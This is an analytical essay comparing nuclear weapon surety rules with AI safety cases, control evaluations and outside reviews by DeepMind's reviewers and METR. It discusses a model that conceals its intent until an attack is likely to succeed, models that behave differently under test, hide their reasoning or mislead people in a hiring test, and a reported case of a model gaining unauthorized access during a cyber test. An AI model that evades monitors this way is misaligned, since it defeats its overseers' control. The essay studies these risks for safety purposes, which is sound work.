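An engineer who knows the temperature at which a weak link fails can predict how it will behave in a fire without testing it in one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, say that traditional safety cases grew out of systems that are predictable in this way, where the same inputs produce the same outputs and engineers understand how the components behave. AI developers instead discover many of a model's abilities after training it, and its behavior can change with the wording of a request or with further training.

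As AI models grow, their average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, and researchers have used such curves to forecast the performance of larger models. But a curve fitted to an average over many predictions doesn't show what a model will do on one particular task.

Strategic behavior can also change suddenly when ability changes smoothly. A model might attack only if it expects to succeed more than half the time. Testers would see no attacks from three successive versions with a 20%, 30% and 40% chance of success, and from that trend they would predict none from the fourth. But if the fourth version had a 60% chance, it would attack at every opportunity.

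Control evaluations avoid this mistake because the red team makes the model attack. The testers would have seen success rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, which would have given them good reason to worry about the fourth version. But the trend holds only while the best attack stays the same. If the fourth version uses a new kind of attack, its success rate could be far above 60%, and the testers would have had no warning of this from the three earlier results.

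### Being watched

Engineers put a data recorder inside the mock B61-12 before they crashed it. The recorder made the test unit slightly different from a real bomb, but they could weigh the recorder and allow for the difference. They had no reason to worry that carrying a recorder would make the bomb perform better in the test.

A model may recognize a test and act differently than it would in real use. If it can't tell the two apart, it can't deliberately behave differently in them, even if it isn't indifferent to being observed. A developer can make them harder to tell apart by building tests out of real tasks and by occasionally planting test material in real ones.

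Testers must remove every reliable clue that distinguishes a test from real use, because a single one could let the model tell them apart. The stakes may be such a clue. A company can simulate control of a payment system, but giving a suspect model control of a real one as a test would be reckless. The opportunities that most need testing are therefore among the hardest to imitate.

The premise matters less in a control evaluation, where the red team tells the model to attack, than when a developer takes good behavior in tests as evidence that the model won't attack.

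### How the surety rules treat deliberate acts

Nuclear weapons have human opponents too, including thieves, saboteurs and disloyal insiders. American rules handle them differently from accidents.

In its 2026 surety order, the Department of Energy sorts unauthorized acts by intent. Safety covers a technician's slip or a well-meant shortcut, while use control covers acts meant to cause an unauthorized nuclear detonation or to gain control of a weapon. The limits of one in a billion and one in a million fall under detonation safety. For use control, the department requires protective design features but gives no probability. The rule that two independent measures must interrupt every credible path to a detonation also covers only paths that begin without malice.

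The department also says that new weapons *must* have design features that prevent a detonation in an adverse environment or after an unauthorized act, but only that they *should* have features that prevent deliberate unauthorized use after a malevolent act.

A second order, the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), deals mainly with malevolent acts. Evaluators must judge whether the controls are adequate against existing and emerging credible threats, including insiders, cyberattacks and malicious parts slipped into the supply chain. The order sets no maximum probability that an attack will succeed.

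The Defense Department's safety manual also applies its numerical limits to detonations caused by malfunctioning components. It sets no failure rate for the coded locks that "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts or for the devices that disable a warhead if someone tampers with it. According to the department's public handbook, the chance of accidentally activating a strong link, a switch that blocks arming energy, is far less than one in a million, but this figure applies to naturally occurring sources such as lightning and static electricity.

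The rules on deliberate acts do contain another kind of number, the specific delay times that the Department of Energy sets for use-control equipment in a classified attachment. Specifying a delay makes sense against an opponent because it can be compared with the time guards need to respond. A lock that resists attack for an hour is good enough if guards notice the attack at once and arrive in 20 minutes, but not if they take two hours. The Defense Department accordingly plans its security around deterring, detecting, delaying, denying and defeating an intruder. It tests the result in force-on-force exercises, in which some participants play the attackers, so weapon security already relies on a kind of red team for deliberate acts.

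The two-person rule is another safeguard against insiders. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognize an incorrect procedure. The departments screen everyone in advance and keep evaluating them. They don't multiply two probabilities of disloyalty, as one might multiply the failure probabilities of two safety subsystems, which would assume that the two people never conspire. An AI developer who uses one copy of a model to monitor another has even less reason to assume independence, since the two copies have the same training and might have the same aims.

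The rules don't divide neatly into numerical limits for accidents and qualitative standards for deliberate acts. The Energy Department's basic surety standards are qualitative even for accidents, and numbers appear only in the more detailed requirements for weapon design. The department's definition of an "adverse environment" includes deliberate acts. Classified rules may also contain figures that the public ones leave out. The published rules don't explain why deliberate acts have no probability limit, so they don't prove that such a limit would be meaningless. Still, the government requires one in a million for accidents and has published no equivalent for sabotage.

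### If models blunder more than they scheme

The argument so far has assumed a patient and consistent opponent, and current AI models may not be much like that. If most of their failures are unintentional mistakes, accident statistics could cover most of the risk.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested a version of this idea at Anthropic. They asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split the errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model always picks the same wrong answer. *Variance* is the part that changes. They then defined

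$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

For example, if a model's estimates are 3 too high on average and have a standard deviation of 4, the squared bias is 9, the variance is 16, and the error-incoherence is 64%. A value of zero means the model always fails in the same way.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about AI safety. The share of the models' error that came from variance grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. When the team repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it gave a different response nearly every time.

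Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest, though that second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, they learned the right target faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

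The study drew heavy criticism. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" has little to do with the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, even if it hardly ever made a mistake. In the discussion under the post, members of the team conceded that they had overstated some implications, especially for superintelligent systems, and that they had measured only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts. They revised their summary but maintained that a deceptive schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about the same unwanted outcome. They also maintained that errors dominated by variance are less dangerous, because separate copies wouldn't all pursue the same wrong aim.

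*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. One difficulty is that models reason longer about harder questions, so the effects of length and difficulty are hard to separate. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and found that the longer attempts were much less consistent but about equally accurate. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main observation but argues that the paper's single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

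Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, adds a kind of failure that is neither random nor purposeful, in which a model's answers might drift steadily away from the truth while staying consistent with one another and passing the usual checks. Kinne thinks the study's advice to concentrate on accidents doesn't follow from measurements on tests with fixed correct answers.

For a safety limit, the most important objection is that error-incoherence is a share of error, while a limit applies to a rate. Suppose a model causes 10,000 harmful failures a year and 99.9% of them are blunders. The other ten are deliberate and may be aimed at the greatest harm. None of the study's tasks gave a model real safeguards to defeat, so the study can't show how many deliberate failures to expect. Developers have also built far more capable models than the ones it tested.

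Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. If developers train a model toward the wrong goal, its pursuit of that goal counts as bias, and the researchers worry that this bias would come to dominate as other errors shrink. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, but a misaligned model might have one.

Inconsistency could still protect against the patient model that waits for a double failure. To succeed, the model must behave well on hundreds of thousands of tasks in a row. Suppose it makes a premature attempt on one task in 10,000, and the developer catches the attempt. The formula for false alarms, with $q$ as the rate of premature attempts, then gives a chance of about 1% that a double failure comes first. If the rate is one in a million, the chance rises to 50%.

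This protection works only if the developer recognizes that the premature attempt was deliberate. A high rate of accidents makes a schemer more likely to slip, but it also makes the slip harder to recognize. When ordinary blunders outnumber deliberate acts by 1,000 to one, reviewers might dismiss the attempt as another blunder and let the model continue.

A developer can measure how often a model has accidents, such as deleting the wrong file or misreading an instruction, and the rule of three applies as long as the test tasks resemble the real ones. The developer still needs a separate argument for the worst case.

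### Limits on what a model can reach

Some safeguards don't depend on predicting what a model will try. A program on a computer with no network connection can't send data over a network, whatever its aims. Such a limit removes strategies from the worst-case calculation, including ones the red team never imagined.

Nuclear weapon designers have long used limits of this kind. Crews kept the nuclear material of early bombs apart from the explosive, and the Department of Defense still lists removing critical components and storing them separately until an authorized order arrives as one form of use control. The Department of Energy prefers to eliminate hazards in its own plants if possible. Otherwise it calls for an engineered barrier, preferably a passive one, and relies on procedures only where engineering isn't enough. The department also requires research into technologies that would make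 unauthorized use impossible unless someone remanufactured the weapon.

In the earlier example, a company's bookkeeping model might divert more than $1 million in a year, and the company's red team missed a strategy that works 60% of the time. Suppose the company's bank refuses to send more than $2,700 a day from the only account the model can use. The model can then divert at most $985,500 a year, even if the missed strategy works every time and the company never learns that it exists.

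This is closer to the weapon argument than anything a red team can provide, because it covers cases that nobody foresaw. But it is narrower than it looks, because the model might falsify an invoice so that an employee pays it from another account, or persuade someone at the company to raise the limit. The bank's own software could also fail, by accident or under attack, and an attack would raise all the earlier problems.

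The company therefore needs a complete list of the routes from the model to the harm. Weapon engineers can make such a list because only a few kinds of energy can fire a detonator. A company can list its model's accounts, passwords and network connections, but the model can also cause harm through people who read what it writes and act on it. The list is most reliable for a model with a narrow job and few connections.

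Cutting off routes also makes the model less useful, which is the same conflict that weapon designers face between "always" and "never". The daily limit stops the bookkeeping model from paying a legitimate $5,000 bill unless a person approves it, and that person would probably rely on the model's own records to decide.

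## Who reviews the evidence, and how long it stays valid

A company that tries to list every route from its model to some harm needs other people to check the list, because whoever missed a route when writing it will probably miss it again when checking. Weapon designers need reviewers for the same reason. They also need a way to keep a safety argument valid when the weapon changes, and AI systems change far more often than weapons do.

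### Reviewing a weapon design

Designers at Sandia begin with a short statement, which Donnell calls the Nuclear Safety Theme, of how a weapon will use isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. In the much more detailed Nuclear Safety Specification, they explain how the safety subsystems fit together and why the weapon meets both the qualitative standards and the numerical limits in every environment from manufacture to retirement.

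To find out which parts this argument depends on, designers draw a *fault tree*. They write the unwanted event at the top, ask which failures could together produce it, and repeat the question for each failure until they reach individual parts. In a much simplified weapon, a detonation requires that energy gets in, either through both strong links or through the barrier, and that the weak link still works. If $S_1$, $S_2$, $B$ and $L$ stand for failures of the two strong links, the barrier and the weak link, then

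$$\text{detonation} = \big((S_1 \text{ and } S_2) \text{ or } B\big) \text{ and } L.$$

The shortest combination is $B$ and $L$, so the barrier and the weak link deserve more attention than either strong link alone. Sandia's engineers look mainly for single failures that matter by themselves, and occasionally for pairs. They also work in the other direction, from each part to the effects of its failure.

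Peers review the design throughout, as do independent assessors from inside and outside the laboratory. Only the designers have to "prove the design is safe", and everyone else is supposed to challenge the proof aggressively and as early as possible. This favorable account comes from Donnell, who conducts such assessments for Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons. Donnell concedes that some features never meet the ideal of assured safety. Designers fix some of the weaknesses that reviewers find, and the responsible managers and officials at least learn about the rest.

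The Defense Department has its own military-led group that reviews the safety of each weapon system. In an earlier edition of its safety manual, the Department of Defense (1996) wrote that evaluators apply four qualitative standards from early development onward, and that safeguards provide "acceptable assurance" but never absolute assurance. According to Donnell, the departments' review groups judge whether a weapon meets the overall need and recognize that a design may miss a particular requirement, so a weapon can pass review without meeting every one.

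### The stockpile that missed its own criteria

In 1990, Drell, Foster and Townes wrote an outside review of the whole stockpile for Congress. The panel was independent of the weapons program but was familiar with it because Foster had once directed the Livermore laboratory.

The panel's summary, in an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes the safety criteria for modern weapons as very demanding. The military would have to modify or retire most of the stockpile to meet them. For some weapons, the laboratories lacked the data for a credible safety analysis, so nobody could tell how far short of the criteria those weapons fell.

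The panel made four recommendations:

1. Equip every weapon with Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and build all bombs and air-launched cruise missiles with fire-resistant cores and *insensitive high explosive*, which is much harder to set off by accident.
2. Immediately review whether to keep missiles that lack these features, or that carry warheads close to the more dangerous kind of rocket propellant.
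3. Continue the safety studies and give the laboratories enough money for them.
4. Make safety the top priority of the weapons program, and design future weapons to be as safe as practically achievable within reasonable military requirements.

Sandia had already described an early version of the enhanced safety system in 1972, and weapons without it were still in service 18 years later. Internal reviewers could point out the problem, but only the two departments and Congress could pay to replace the weapons.

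Part of the problem disappeared when the Cold War ended. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and ordered the withdrawal of most short-range nuclear weapons. But the Navy kept the W88, a Trident missile warhead that has no insensitive high explosive and sits close to the third-stage propellant.

### When a weapon changes

A weapon's safety argument covers a particular design, so engineers have to make sure the weapons in service still match it. They use the fault tree to decide which features need stricter controls on design changes and manufacture, and mark those features in the design documents with an S inside a pentagon.

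This prevents people from making unnoticed changes, but parts also age. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluating nuclear weapons* explains that the military used to retire most weapons before they were much more than ten years old, whereas some now in service are decades old. Engineers take some new weapons from production to check for manufacturing errors. Later they also test weapons returned from the field, which crews have handled and a submarine or missile may have carried. They turn some of the weapons into mock weapons with sensors in place of the nuclear material.

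Suppose that a share $d$ of the weapons has some defect and engineers examine $n$ weapons chosen at random. They find at least one defective weapon with probability

$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

Sampling 22 weapons gives a 90% chance of finding a defect that affects a tenth of the stockpile, but only a 20% chance of finding one that affects one weapon in 100. Sampling can reveal that a whole production run is deteriorating, but it will usually miss a rare flaw. It supports the claim that the weapons still match the design, and the rest of the case for their safety depends on the design argument.

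When a part wears out, the laboratories sometimes can't remake it because the technology no longer exists. Sandia then redesigns the part with modern technology and has to qualify the new version.

### DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a safety case in 2025 that outsiders could examine in a similar way, though it is an inability argument rather than a control evaluation. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm by scheming unless it had two abilities. The first is *stealth*, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the top 5% of humans. The second is basic *situational awareness*, meaning that the model understands its own circumstances well enough to use them.

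The researchers built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and usually gave each model 50 attempts per test. They told the models to act stealthily or break rules, so the tests measured ability rather than inclination. Among seven models from four companies, the best result was passing two of the five stealth tests and three of the eleven awareness tests.

The safety case would stop applying only when a model passed both at least four of the five stealth tests and at least nine of the awareness tests. A model that passed all five stealth tests but only eight awareness tests would still count as safe. Phuong and colleagues admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the models were far enough below them that moderate changes would not have altered the conclusion.

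The results of a hiring test were less reassuring. People with no assistant or a neutral one almost always chose the better candidate, but people whose assistant was secretly trying to mislead them chose the worse one between 35% and 56% of the time, depending on the assistant. Two Gemini models misled people at least as well as human researchers playing the same part. In some other tests, the human comparisons came from as few as five people, and the researchers running the tests took no measures against sandbagging.

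Six outside reviewers then spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) praise DeepMind for publishing the case and call it unusually explicit about its own weaknesses. But they could not tell if DeepMind had used it to decide whether to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main model it covered, or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which would be harsh if the case was only research.

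Many of their concerns are about what the case covers. It doesn't define "severe harm" or specify whether "the model" includes memory, tools and the software around it. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a small team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also dispute the premise that a human employee under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which DeepMind infers that a model would need exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth. The Knight Capital example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. CrowdStrike's failure passes that threshold and shows that one bad change can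 cause severe harm if it reaches the right system.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that the tests moderately support the claim that the models did poorly on these particular tasks, but only weakly support the claim that the models lacked the abilities in real use. They think tests of a model's outward behavior can never be enough on their own for a decision with such high stakes.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

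METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had more contact with the developer it reviews. The first Anthropic risk report it reviewed was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions.

The report argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones, and probably had no stable dangerous goals. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers agreed that the risk was low. Their main doubt was whether the model might do simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down.

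METR's questions also led to a correction. Developers read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but if training penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to hide it. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised its report. A reviewer who only tested the model would probably not have found this. Still, METR had to take much on trust. It managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers, and it couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

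METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, such a period is good evidence that failures are not common, but it does little to rule out a model that waits before misbehaving.

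A record may also show no incidents because nobody noticed them. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorized access to another organization's system during a cybersecurity test. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed this case. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

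The next review, in May, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but METR (2026) found that the company's report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* limits the conclusion to Opus 4.6 and less capable models.

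By August 2026 Anthropic was rating the risk from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was to agree, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it removed nothing.

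Arguing that an AI model is safe because its capabilities are limited is like arguing that a weapon is safe because a part is missing, which is true only until somebody installs the part. AI developers are trying to make their models more capable, so they are steadily removing the main reason METR agreed.

### Assessors inside the company

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, because the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval.

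Anthropic can still remove customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR may describe the kind of material removed and object publicly if it thinks Anthropic has removed too much. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. The article also reports that OpenAI has promised a similar approach, and that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations.

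The restriction on details of how a model is built could affect a safety review. In 2025 METR asked Anthropic to confirm that its model did not do especially large amounts of computing between one visible piece of text and the next, since such a model might plan something without writing it down. An assessor might need to know how the model is built to check Anthropic's answer. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks, because evaluators may also work for other companies, but generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it.

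Even with good access, assessors may not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only such authority as Anthropic can revoke. METR itself had disclosed the social ties. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the right to publish without approval answers part of the criticism, but not the objection about authority. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR accepts no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

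### Who can refuse

Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic would still decide what to do.

Reviewers of weapons often have no veto either. The Drell panel could only make recommendations, and Sandia's assessors inform their managers. But the Defense Department, which doesn't design the warhead, takes delivery of it and writes the safety rules under which crews may operate it, so the laboratory can't put its own product into service. That separation is useful even though the department wants weapons that work and so is hardly neutral.

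Secrecy limits both fields in different ways. Weapon reviewers can hold security clearances, so the government can show them evidence that the public never sees. The public has to trust the government to review itself, unless Congress asks for a report like Drell's. AI assessors are outside the company and can publish more freely, but readers still don't see everything that shaped their judgment. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

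### How soon a control evaluation lapses

A change in the system can break the bounding-adversary argument. If a company replaces the model with a more capable one, the new model may be able to achieve more than the red team did in the old test. If the company gives the same model a new tool, such as access to email, the tool may allow attacks that nobody could have tried in the test. In either case, the evaluation lapses on the day of the change unless the company can show that the change doesn't help an attacker.

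DeepMind's results show that closely related models of the same generation can score very differently. Phuong and colleagues considered their safety case valid for a tested model and its "immediate successors". In one stealth test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which spends more computing on each problem, scored 65. The best humans averaged 76. In a test of situational awareness, the success rate rose from 22% to 78%. The safety case still held because Deep Think did worse than Pro on two other stealth tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists as a limitation that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

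A safety margin can keep an evaluation valid through small improvements. Suppose that a red team succeeds 1% of the time, the company's limit is 5%, and each new model makes attacks somewhat more likely to succeed, so that the rate doubles every four months. The margin then lasts

$$4 \times \log_2 5 \approx 9.3 \text{ months}.$$

If progress becomes twice as fast, the margin lasts less than five. This example is invented, but the acceleration may be real. Chan and Huamani report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR did not measure success at attacking safeguards. A new kind of attack could also use up the whole margin at once.

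Outside reviews have taken longer than some of these changes. Barrett and colleagues' review is dated April 2026, about 13 months after the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that DeepMind tested. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. The reviewers agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, and also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic had released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

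Weapon engineers destroy expensive hardware in their accident tests, but AI testers can rerun automated attacks on every new model at little cost. It takes longer to look for attacks that the new model or tool makes possible, and to check that the argument still holds. Assessors who already work inside the company could start on this before a release.

Developers could also borrow change control from the weapon laboratories. A company would list the features on which its control evaluation depends, such as the model version, the tools, the monitor and the share of work that people review, and nobody could change one without a fresh assessment. Barrett and colleagues make the related recommendation that a safety case specify what observed behavior would invalidate it. Under change control, a company that updates its models every few weeks would have to change its system less often or pay for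 reviewers who are always at work.
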